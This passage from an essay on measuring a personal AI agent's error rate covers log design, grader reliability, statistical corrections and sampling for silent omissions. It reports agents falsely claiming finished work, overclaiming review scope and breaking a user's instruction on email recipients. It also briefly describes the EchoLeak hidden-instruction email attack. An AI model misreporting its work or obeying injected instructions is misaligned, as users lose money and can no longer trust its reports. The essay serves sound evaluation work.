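This scale is also an untested proposal. Its obvious weakness is that a friend's ten-minute wait ranks as worse than the user losing $2,000. Recording the amount of money separately helps, and the user can decide in advance that any loss above, say, a week's income belongs in level 4. "Nobody can put it right" also has to refer to the loss, not the act, because most misdirected emails do no lasting damage even though no one can unsend them.

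The same error can cause different levels of harm in different homes. Willison (2025) quotes a report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted most of the files on a user's Mac because its clean-up command included the entire home directory. This error would cost a user with a backup from the night before an evening, but it would be level 4 for a user without a backup.

The levels only rank harms. Averaging them would require weights, as in the Princeton team's safety score, and it is hard to say how many late fees equal one set of lost photographs. It is better to report the number of harms at each level.

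The log needs to record both how many errors the agent makes and how many take effect. Suppose an agent drafts 100 emails and gets ten wrong, and the user catches nine of those before they go out. The agent's error rate is 10%, but only 1% of the emails are sent with an error. The second figure depends on the user's checking as well as on the agent, so if the user gets bored and stops reading the drafts, it rises to 10% although the agent hasn't changed.

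Errors caught by automatic checks should be counted too. One of Meiklejohn's checks blocks the agent from uploading code when its tests are out of date. Each blocked attempt is still an error by the agent. If the log left these attempts out, the agent would appear to improve when only the checks had improved. Pan and colleagues list, as a separate safety measure, the share of violations blocked before they have any outside effect.

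NCC MERP, which classifies medication errors, treats an omission as an error that reaches the patient. Omissions by a personal agent need a slightly different rule. If the user notices an unpaid bill the day before it is due, the omission has had no effect yet, and the log can record it as caught in time.

### One log entry

A detailed log doesn't help if the user gives up on it after a week. Collecthive's *Incident mining* describes a log with only four fields: the time, a one-line description, an identifier for the session, and the folder the agent was working in. The log held 24 incidents after four days. The user had set up a single command for logging, reasoning that nobody will spend more than five seconds on it in the middle of the night. Because the session identifier leads back to the full conversation, the user can fill in other details later, perhaps once a week.

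Successes need only a tally mark with the date and type of task, but without them there is no denominator. An error gets a full entry. Here is an invented one, for the television refund:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | No. 147, television price match, under the standing request to watch for savings |
| Date of the opportunity | 14 October 2026 |
| Standard | Claim submitted before the shop's deadline, and the user told the true outcome |
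| Outcome | Fail: the form did not submit, and the agent reported that it had |
| Kind | False report of completion; omission |
| Took effect? | Yes, the deadline passed on 24 October |
| Severity | Level 2, $300 |
| Who bore the loss | The user |
| Who noticed, and when | The user, from a bank statement, on 2 November |
| Silent for | 19 days |
| Model | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Harness | OpenClaw, last updated 3 October |
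| Permissions | Read and send email, use the browser, ask before paying |
| User's corrections | Phoned the shop, which refused; told the agent to save confirmation pages |
| User's time | 25 minutes |
| Cause | Form failures, second this month |
| Outside attack? | No |
| Graded by | The user |
| Evidence | Saved copy of the conversation |

Most of these fields have a precedent. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that reports of agent incidents include the exact version of the model and system, the tools the agent had, and the relevant parts of its activity log. Wu adds how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. In Wu's own log, failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The longest was a backup that kept failing, so any later deletion could have been permanent.

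The log should include the user's time, because a correct result can still take more effort than it is worth. Meiklejohn's festival pages eventually worked, after five more rounds of changes and an hour of telling the agent what was broken. An entry with only the final outcome would count this task as a pass and leave out that extra work.

The log needs a separate line for the harness, which can change while the model stays the same. Early in 2026, users of Claude Code complained for about two months that its work had got worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in the harness and none in the models (Willison, 2026). One was a change on 26 March that was meant to clear the agent's older thinking once, after an idle hour, but kept clearing it on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. A log that named only the model would have shown no change.

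When the user can't see the version, the dates of the entries are the best substitute. If the company later admits to a fault, the user can check which entries fall in the period when it occurred.

Saving the conversation matters for a similar reason, because the company may delete its own copy. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. The invented refund failure went unnoticed for 19 days. If it had gone unnoticed for more than 30, the company's copy would have been deleted under that default before anyone knew to look for it.

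### Losses from outside attacks

An agent that reads email takes in text from anyone who has the user's address. In 2025, security researchers showed that a single message with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, after the researchers reported it. If a criminal had used it first, the victim might reasonably have blamed the criminal and not the agent.

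The loss should still count as the agent's error, because a person who gives an agent access to their email wants to know the chance of losing something, whatever the cause. Hostile email is a normal part of having an inbox, and Pan and colleagues hold that anyone making a claim about reliability has to state the conditions of use, including adversarial ones. In their analysis of EchoLeak, Ezell and colleagues treat the malicious email as one contributing factor, alongside Copilot's failure to filter it out and its possible failure to tell the attacker's commands from the user's.

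There is a good argument for also reporting losses from attacks involving the agent on a separate line, because their frequency depends on what attackers are doing that month. One successful campaign could double the error rate of an agent whose ordinary work hasn't changed. Attacks that never involved the agent, such as a thief using a password from an old data leak, don't belong in the log.

Some users will test their agent by sending it a trick email, which is useful but doesn't count as an incident. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident*, a public registry, marks harm as real only when a real party suffered real consequences, and classifies a proof of concept as a demonstration even when it targets a live system. A household log can likewise leave tests out of both the error count and the task count.

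### Harm to other people

Ezell and colleagues use the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which covers harm to health, rights, property, communities and the environment, whoever suffers it. A wasted evening would hardly qualify, so a household log needs a lower threshold, but it should still count harm to anyone.

Those people don't keep the log, so harms to them can go unrecorded. In one of Meiklejohn's incidents, the agent changed the app's database to remove duplicate concerts. It treated two performances by the same band at the same venue on the same day as one, which destroyed users' records of which shows they had attended. Meiklejohn found out, but a user who lost an entry may never have noticed, or may have assumed they forgot to save it.

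A personal agent can also harm people other than its user. It might give a neighbour's phone number to a plumber, or tell a friend to come on the wrong evening. These harms get recorded only if someone complains, and people are often too polite to complain about a friend's assistant. The user can find people who could have been affected in the agent's sent messages and bookings, and ask a few of them whether anything went wrong. The user should grade each harm by how serious it was for the person harmed, since a mix-up that the user found funny may have wasted someone else's evening.

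The standard also has to cover effects on other people. An agent that books tables at three restaurants and cancels two of them an hour before dinner may serve its user very well. It would then pass any standard that covers only the user's evening, and the log would omit the effect on the two restaurants.

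## Checking the agent's work and correcting for checking errors

Someone has to decide whether each outcome in the log met its standard. For the invented television refund it was the user, who looked at a bank statement and saw that no money had arrived. The agent had already reported the same task as done. The person or model that makes this decision is the grader, and a household has four candidates:

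| Grader | What it sees | What it costs | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Everything it did, but not always the result | Almost nothing | Reports unfinished work as finished |
| The user | Whatever results reach them, and what they wanted | Time, which the agent was supposed to save | Checks less as trust grows |
| An outside person | Whatever the user shows them | A favour or a fee, and some privacy | Doesn't know what the user wanted |
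| A second model | The logs and accounts the user connects | A little money, and another system with access to private data | Believes confident wording and follows hints |

### What agents report about their own work

Most of the evidence on agents' reports of their own work comes from programming, where full logs are available. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agent had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. They also studied 339 claims that agents had taken back after a user challenged them, and found that 69% overstated success. In one case, the agent said it had repaired a database, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors.

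In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve recent models to review sets of files and describe the review's scope. The agents opened every file in only 32% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of the other runs, the agent's final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention that some files were unopened. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. Summarising 60 emails every morning is a similar job, so an agent's claim that it went through everything is weak evidence that it did.

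*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) provides the closest evidence to household errands. It uses AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, calendar, payment and shopping apps. Among 1,879 failed runs in which the agent recorded a verdict on its own work, 76% were marked as successes. Those agents used old models such as GPT-4o. Advani also examined newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. On that benchmark, 45% of failures in the airline tasks ended with a false claim of success, compared with only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result.

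These are shares of failures, so an agent's "done" is still some evidence of success. The τ²-bench runs included 8,146 successes and 616 false claims of success. If the agent announced success in every successful run, about 7% of its announcements were false. But someone who relied on those announcements to log failures would have missed 616 of the 1,730, or 36%.

According to *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), asking an agent directly about the state of a task often gets it to give a report it had left out, but doesn't correct a wrong report.

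### How users' checking declines

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a machine's work less as it comes to seem dependable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers decided whether to approve a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than a user would. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check. It found that real users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. A household may therefore do better with a few substantial checks than with constant small ones.

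The same decline shows up over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. The reviewers approved 30.1% of the code in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. The study did not measure the code's quality, so the reviewers may have been right to relax because the agents had improved.

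Checking the agent's work less carefully over time can be reasonable, but it distorts a log of the agent's errors. Suppose the agent gets 10% of tasks wrong all year, and the user notices 80% of the errors in January but only half of them in June. The logged error rate will fall from 8% to 5%, although the agent hasn't changed.

Users can't reliably correct for this by remembering how carefully they checked. In the interviews reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI, and some didn't notice at the time that they were checking less. Experienced users of Claude Code also give it more freedom than new users, who approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.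 It is safer to choose the tasks to check at random and to check them equally thoroughly every month.

### Outside people and second models

An outside person isn't used to trusting the agent, but also doesn't know that the hotel had to be within walking distance of the wedding. They can grade only against a written standard, and even then people disagree. In Yang and colleagues' study, two researchers independently sorted false claims into eleven types using the same records. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also left 56 of 395 claims unsorted because the records didn't show clearly what had happened. A household log needs a "can't tell" option for such cases.

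A second model doesn't get bored and gives much the same answer each time, but those answers can still be wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that a model grader agreed with itself 98.2% of the time on τ²-bench, but with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time.

Advani tested why model graders make mistakes, measuring the chance that a grader would rank a real success above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing. No combination of five models and five sets of instructions did better than 0.65, even when the grader had the full task specification. The graders treated confident closing messages as proof of success, so words like "successfully" raised a run's score whether or not the agent had succeeded.

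Those graders were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones do better at a related task. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that splits a report into separate claims and checks each one against the agent's log, guided by their list of common false claims. It scored 93% on a measure that balances misses against false alarms. The same model scored about 80% when they only asked it to find unfaithful claims, so a user who sets up a model grader should give it a checklist and the full log. Even this checker would miss a refund that the shop accepted but never paid, because the agent's log would not show the missing payment.

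### Checking the result itself

A check of the final state looks at what the agent changed rather than what it said, and the two can differ. In one task from *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, the user asks the agent never to copy his wife on emails to vendors. Claude Opus 5.5 promised not to, then copied her on a reply to a tile studio in all three runs. A grader who read only the promise would pass the agent, but the list of recipients shows the error.

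An accurate report from an agent can also hide a failure. In another task, agents had to buy a set of candles using a 15% discount code that appeared only on the cart page. Several never found the code but truthfully reported paying $62, which was within the user's limit.

At home, the user can check the final state in the sent folder, on the shop's order page, on the bank statement or by calling the restaurant. The source should be one the agent didn't write. A bank statement shows that a bill was paid but not whether the agent asked first, so the user needs the agent's log to check that. Wajo used a model grader only for what it couldn't check from the final state or the log.

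Some results take weeks to appear. A refund may take ten days to arrive, and the user can confirm that the agent cancelled a subscription only when next month's charge doesn't appear. Advani notes that false successes of this kind go unnoticed until the damage has built up. The user can mark such tasks as pending and write down a date to check them again.

Pending tasks also affect the error rate. Suppose the agent did 40 tasks in November, and by the end of the month the user has found two errors and ten tasks are still pending. The true rate could be from 5% (2/40) to 30% (12/40). Dropping the pending tasks gives 6.7% (2/30), but that is probably too low, since slow tasks tend to depend on other companies and have more ways to fail. When comparing months, the user should allow the same waiting time for each, or the latest month will usually look best.

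### What Wajo found when it reread the violations

When Wajo's staff reread the flagged trap runs, they sorted the flags into mistakes by the grader, harms that a careful reader could dispute, and clear harms. They also reported violations that the graders had missed:

| System | Trap runs flagged | Grader's mistake | Disputable | Clear harm | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 46 of 174 | 1 | 30 | 15 | 1 |
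| GLM 5.3 Flash | 72 of 175 | 3 | 35 | 34 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43 of 174 | 3 | 25 | 15 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 of 169 | 3 | 18 | 27 | 1 |
| Fo without guardrails | 20 of 173 | 3 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Fo | 10 of 172 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Of the graders' 239 flags, only 15 were outright mistakes, but 128 were disputable, which is a larger problem. GLM 5.3 Flash broke the user's trust in 41% of its trap runs if every flag counts, but in 19% if only clear harms count. A better grader would not remove this difference, which comes from how strict the standard is. A user who finds many disputable cases in their own log should rewrite the standard for future tasks and report the results of old tasks both with and without the disputable cases.

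The count of missed violations is probably too low. Wajo's staff could only find a miss in a run they reread, and Wajo doesn't report how many unflagged runs they reread. The staff were also judging their own company's product, and they found no clear harms.

### Correcting the flagged rate

If a grader's error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their effect. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of real errors that the grader flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of correct outcomes that it passes. Let θ be the true error rate and p the share of tasks flagged. The flags consist of real errors that the grader caught and correct outcomes that it wrongly flagged:

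p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = (Se + Sp − 1) × θ + (1 − Sp)

and therefore

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders. If a grader flags 12% of tasks, catches 80% of real errors (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of correct tasks (its specificity), the true error rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 = 9.3%. In 1,000 tasks, that means about 93 real errors, of which the grader catches about 75. It also wrongly flags about 45 of the 907 correct tasks, which brings the total to 120 flags, or 12%.

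The correction matters most when errors are rare, because false alarms then outnumber real errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the same grader would flag 5.8% of tasks. If the true rate were above 20%, it would flag fewer tasks than actually contain errors.

The user has to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from tasks that a person has also checked. Suppose the grader has marked 500 tasks, and the user has measured its accuracy on 20 known errors and 80 known correct outcomes. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17% around the 9.3% estimate. About two-thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, so checking more tasks that went well would narrow the interval most.

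Both numbers also depend on what counts as a violation. By Wajo's counts, the graders' specificity on GLM 5.3 Flash's trap runs was about 97% if the disputable cases count as violations and 73% if they don't.

The checker's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) also depend on whose work it is checking. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured Se + Sp − 1, the denominator in the correction, for one model grading biology answers and found 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. Dividing by a number near zero magnifies errors, and using the same correction for both models can reverse their ranking.

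The same could happen when comparing the agent with the user. Suppose both get 10% of tasks wrong, and the grader's sensitivity is 80% for both, but its specificity is 95% for the agent and 90% for the user, because it marks some of the user's terse but correct emails as wrong. It then flags 17% of the user's tasks. Correcting that figure with the agent's specificity gives the user an error rate of 16%, so the agent appears much better than the user even though their error rates are equal. The user's work needs its own set of checked tasks. So does each new version of the agent, since *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that each release changes the work the grader has to assess.

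### Letting a model grade everything and checking a sample

Prediction-powered inference doesn't require sensitivity or specificity. A model grades every task, a person checks a random sample, and the average difference between them corrects the model's overall figure. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, give a formula that amounts to

estimate = model's rate on all tasks + (person's rate on the sample − model's rate on the sample)

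Suppose the model flags 12% of 400 tasks. The user checks a random 50 of the 400 and finds four errors (8%), while the model flagged five of the 50 (10%). The corrected estimate of the error rate is 12% + (8% − 10%) = 10%. It is higher than the user's 8% because the sample contained a smaller share of flagged tasks than the full log.

This correction removes the model's bias on average, however large, as long as the sample is random and the person's grades are right. If the person checked only flagged tasks, they would find the model's false alarms but none of its misses. The sample also has to come from all the tasks the agent could have acted on, rather than from its list of actions. Finding the tasks it silently discarded takes a separate search.

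Using a poor model's grades makes the estimate noisier than the user's checks alone would. A refinement called PPI++ therefore weights the model's grades, and the weight falls towards zero if they are uninformative. With the ideal weight, the grader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would make an estimate from 50 checks about as precise as one from 91 checks without the model, if the true error rate were 9.3% and the model had graded far more tasks than the user checked.

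But the user has to estimate the weight from the same few checks, and Mani and colleagues show that with a small sample this can add more error than the model's grades remove. For normally distributed scores, the model helps only if the correlation between its grades and the person's exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of checks. That threshold is 0.28 for 15 checks and 0.14 for 50, though it is only a rough guide for pass-or-fail grades. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses stricter rules based on simulations. For the model to be worth using, these require at least 15 human-checked cases and a squared correlation of at least 0.4. Arawjo considers a model below 0.2 too poor to use. The example grader's squared correlation is 0.45, just above the 0.4 minimum.

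Fifteen checks are still very few when errors are rare. If the agent gets 5% of tasks wrong, a random sample of 15 will contain no errors 46% of the time, and the user will then learn nothing about which errors the grading model misses. High agreement doesn't show that the grading model catches errors either, because one that passed every task would agree with the user 95% of the time.

### Hiding who did the work

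A grader who knows whether the agent or the user did a task may grade one of them more leniently. In January 2025, the reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study approved 31% of agents' code changes and 38% of people's in the same projects. By June they approved agents' changes about 10 percentage points more often than people's. Because the reviewers could see who wrote the code, it is hard to tell whether the agents got better or the reviewers' attitudes changed.

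Masking means hiding from the grader whether the agent or the user did each task. Users remember which tasks they did, so an outside person or a second model has to do the grading. Someone other than the grader, or a simple script, can copy the facts that the standard mentions into the same form for every task. For a hotel, these might be the price, dates, distance and cancellation terms. The form should leave out names, signatures, the agent's commentary and the time of the booking, since a booking made at four in the morning could reveal that the agent made it. The tasks should then go to the grader in random order.

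The grader shouldn't know what result the user expects. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a model grader that inspected a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly. It still marked the run as failed because a false note from a supposed expert had suggested a problem.

The user can test the masking by asking the grader to guess who did each task. If the agent and the user each did 20 tasks and the grader guesses 28 of the 40 correctly, the masking has probably failed, because someone guessing at random would do that well less than 1% of the time.

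Hiding who wrote something is hardest when the wording itself is being graded, as in a letter to a landlord. Length and layout can reveal the author and also affect the grade. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites studies in which model graders favoured longer answers and rich formatting swayed both models and people. Some models also favour their own writing, so the grader should come from a different model family than the agent.

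Deleting the agent's sign-off probably won't hide which letter it wrote. Advani trained simple text classifiers to tell false successes from real ones. A classifier given only the closing message scored 0.934, where 1 is perfect, and one given everything except the closing message scored 0.924. Telling an agent from a person is a different task, but clues to authorship are probably just as widely spread. Rewriting both letters in neutral prose would hide more of them, but it would also remove the tone the grader is supposed to judge. A workable compromise is to mask facts such as the recipient, the date and any private details, grade the tone separately, and note that the grader could probably tell who wrote the letter.

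## Finding what the agent silently missed

A grader can only mark the outcomes it is given, and a log that relies on what the user notices will tend to include the agent's wrong actions but leave out its silent omissions. If an agent books the wrong hotel, the confirmation email or the card charge may prompt the user to look, but if it archives a letter about a hospital appointment, nothing prompts the user to check before the day of the appointment.

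### Why omissions leave no trace

Omissions can outnumber harmful actions. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs on τ-bench. The agent had done something that put the customer's goal out of reach in only 66 of them (11%). In the rest, it stopped while the goal was still achievable and closed with a fluent reply. Many of these runs ended with the agent passing the customer to a human, so the customer would have known that the job was unfinished. But when the researchers had a model grade the transcripts, its confidence was no better than chance at telling failed runs from successful ones.

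The agent often doesn't notice the problem either. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes tests in which agents noticed various tool faults about 32 percentage points less often when there was no error message. They missed these quiet faults in 41% of trials, and sometimes smoothed over the inconsistency in their report to the user. An agent that receives only half of a month's emails because of a glitch may well summarise that half without looking for the rest.

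### Omissions in AI clinical notes

Omissions are easiest to measure when the grader already knows what should be there. AI scribes, which listen to a medical appointment and draft the clinical note, are a good example because the physician was in the room. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and graded 356 of them. In the survey, they reported whether the draft left out anything they would have included without the AI.

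The physicians found omissions in 64 notes (18%), more than had invented content (11.5%) or material the scribe had wrongly included (9.3%). They graded each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Of the 64 omissions, 45 got a 1 or a 2, and seven got a 4 or a 5. In one of the worst, the note left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

The 18% is a rough estimate. The physicians were volunteers, and most graded fewer than the 20 notes requested, so the sample wasn't random. They also graded from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they would have missed any detail the scribe left out that they had also forgotten.

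The omission rate also depends on the unit counted, as it does with email summaries. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* counts individual data points, such as a drug's name or strength, in simulated medication histories. A scribe with video as well as sound omitted 10 of 2,160 data points, or 0.5%. This rate isn't comparable with the 18% above, which counts whole notes.

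Unlike these physicians, a personal agent's user usually hasn't seen the original material, so they have to find out what the agent should have caught before they can count its omissions.

### Sampling the discard pile

Lawyers face the same problem when a lawsuit obliges one side to hand over its relevant documents. Software and human reviewers sort a collection that can run to millions, and the other side wants to know which relevant documents they missed. In an elusion test, someone reviews a random sample of the discarded documents, typically 1,000 to 2,400 according to the law firm Sidley. In a 2023 dispute described in a ruling on FindLaw, the company Deal Genius found two relevant documents in a sample of 2,397 from 590,706 discarded documents. At that rate, the full set would contain about 490 relevant documents.

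To find messages the agent missed in an inbox, the user first tells it to archive messages and never delete them. At the end of the month, the user lists everything the agent archived without mentioning. This list should come from the mail provider, since the agent's own log may be incomplete. The user then picks 300 of these messages at random and checks whether each one meets a written standard, such as "needed a reply or some action from me". At ten seconds a message, this takes 50 minutes.

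Suppose the agent archived 3,000 messages, and three in a random sample of 300 needed a reply. That is an elusion rate of 1%, which suggests that the agent missed 30 of the 3,000. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.2% to 2.9%, or roughly 6 to 87 messages.

The more useful figure is recall, the share of everything that mattered that the agent surfaced. If it surfaced 270 messages that mattered, then

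recall = 270 / (270 + 30) = 90%

with a range of about 76% (270/357) to 98% (270/276). A low elusion rate doesn't guarantee high recall. If the agent had surfaced only ten messages that mattered, the same 30 misses would mean a recall of 25%.

The range is wide because the sample contained only three misses. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* gives an example with three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078, where the interval is 0.06% to 0.81%. The top of that interval is about 14 times the bottom, as in the inbox example.

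The user can save time by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, but then has to calculate each group separately. Suppose 2,700 of the archived messages are bulk mail and 300 are from people. The user reads 100 bulk messages and finds no misses, then reads 150 personal ones and finds three. The estimate is

2,700 × 0/100 + 300 × 3/150 = 6 missed messages

Lumping the samples together would give 3,000 × 3/250 = 36, which is far too many because personal messages make up 60% of the sample but only 10% of the pile.

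A pile of rejected items can contain misses even when a sample of it shows none. For *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of climate research, a model screened the papers and the researchers checked 60 that it had rejected with medium confidence. None of the 60 was relevant, but nine had seemed promising enough to need a closer look, so the researchers rescreened all the other medium-confidence rejections and recovered 12 relevant papers.

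### What a discard sample overlooks

An agent can also miss things in messages it didn't discard. Suppose the school emails about a trip, and the agent adds the date to the calendar and files the message as handled, but overlooks the consent form in the attachment. The user won't find that omission by checking the messages the agent discarded.

In legal document review, estimated recall can be much higher than actual recall. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes a hypothetical collection of five million documents. Reviewers marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and the software discarded the other four million unread. A sample suggests that 80,000 of the unread documents are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000/330,000, or 76%. But further samples suggest that the reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000 relevant documents and that only 225,000 of those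 they accepted were relevant. Recall is then 225,000/605,000, or 37%. The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit when a court orders a more thorough search, but two courts have recently required samples of all three groups of documents (accepted, rejected and unread).

A study by the law firm Redgrave found a similar gap in a real case. A review tool reported 100% recall because a sample of its discards contained nothing relevant. An expert then reviewed a random sample of 1,000 from all 45,004 documents and judged 73 relevant, of which the review had found 64%. The tool had shown most of the missed documents to junior lawyers, who rejected them.

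Some of that gap is disagreement about what counts as relevant. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) point out that the junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those the lawyers accepted. A user grading their own inbox avoids disagreements between people, but may still judge the same message differently a few months later.

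Graders also tend to be too lenient when they want the test to go well. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, compared elusion tests with a fuller test during a lawsuit over a defunct Irish insurance company. The fuller test also sampled documents that reviewers had already marked. These are the recall figures for the six categories of document that went through both:

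| Category | Fuller test | Discard sample, original reviewers | Discard sample, new reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 59% | 91% | 40% |

When the original reviewers graded the discards, recall was higher than in the fuller test for five of the six categories. Harbison and colleagues explain that every relevant document a reviewer finds in the discards lowers the recall figure, so reviewers have a reason to apply a stricter standard of relevance. New reviewers didn't reliably fix this, producing a much lower figure for category 9 but a much higher one for category 7. Two of the researchers had developed a rival to the software under test, so the results call for some caution.

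*Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) recommends mixing blind assessments into the review itself. A user could do something similar by mixing the 300 discards with 50 messages that the agent surfaced, removing the labels and grading all 350 in random order. If the user marks many of the surfaced messages as unimportant despite having acted on them at the time, the grading is too strict and the discards probably contain more misses than the user counted.

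If the shop in the earlier example cut the television's price without emailing anyone, the user won't find the missed refund by sampling messages. The user needs a different test for omissions like this.

### Planting items with known answers

The user can also plant test items and check whether the agent deals with them. For example, a friend could put a question in the last paragraph of a long email, or send an invitation that gives the reply date only in the attachment.

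The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a test of this kind. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, gave AI scribe vendors the same two recordings of simulated appointments, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with the recordings. Of the 20 scribes that Ontario approved, 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one note, and six missed them in both. The results are old, since Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that the tests took place before Ontario recommended the scribes to doctors in 2024.

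The companies produced these notes without the evaluators watching. They had to sign a statement that the notes were unedited, but the Auditor General of Ontario points out that they could have processed each recording several times and submitted the best result. A household test should reach the agent the way ordinary tasks do. Asking "did you see Priya's email?" tests only whether the agent can find a message the user has pointed out.

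Suppose the user plants 20 items over three months and the agent handles 17 of them. If real messages are about as hard as the planted ones, the agent surfaces about 85% of the messages that matter. The 270 it surfaced would then be part of a total of 270/0.85 ≈ 318, so it missed about 48. With only 20 planted items, the 95% interval for the 85% is about 62% to 97%, or 9 to 165 missed messages. The discard sample gave a narrower range, so planted items are more useful for omissions that the discard sample can't detect.

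The result also depends heavily on which items the user plants. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted errors into real scientific papers and asked AI systems to find them. In one set-up, GPT-5.5 found 80% of one type of error and 22% of another. A user who planted only easy items could conclude that a poor agent was excellent. The user can make the items realistic by copying the form of messages that mattered last year, including a few that someone overlooked. The planted messages should come from people the agent has seen before, because it may be right to ignore a stranger.

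Planted items can have side effects if they stay in the agent's memory. Wu describes a system alert that ended up in the agent's chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model claimed to be following up on the alert and told the user to change a security setting. Similarly, a fake dentist's appointment could lead an agent to turn down a real invitation. A harmless question from a friend who knows about the test is safer to plant than a bill the agent might pay. Afterwards, the user should remove the item from the inbox, the calendar and the agent's saved notes.

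The user should also test any automatic warnings this way. Wu deliberately breaks things to see whether each check detects the fault. One such test revealed 67 checks that had contained no working code for months and had passed every time. If a household has an alert for unpaid bills, the user could enter an overdue one to see whether the alert goes off.

### Comparing two checkers' lists

After a thorough search, the user still needs to know how many omissions are left. Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that software engineers have used the same method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, treating each inspector's findings as one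 catch.

Suppose the user's partner and a second model each search the same month for omissions, without seeing each other's results. The partner finds 12, the model finds 10, and six are on both lists. The model found six of the partner's 12, so it seems to find about half of all omissions. If its ten are half of the total, the total is 20:

N = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Between them they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about four remain unseen. Chapman's version of the formula, which works better for small numbers, gives almost the same total:

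N = (12 + 1)(10 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 = 19.4

The uncertainty is large, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to about 25.

This calculation assumes that an omission the partner missed is no harder for the model to find than one the partner found. Shared blind spots break this assumption. Suppose there were really 40 omissions, 20 of them in an old email account that neither checker can open. The two lists would be the same, so the formula would still give 20, but 24 omissions would be unseen instead of four.

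The estimate is also too low when some omissions are harder to spot than others. If each checker finds 90% of 20 obvious omissions and 10% of 20 obscure ones, each list will have about 20 items, with an average of 16.4 in common. The formula then gives about 24 (20 × 20 / 16.4), but the true total is 40.

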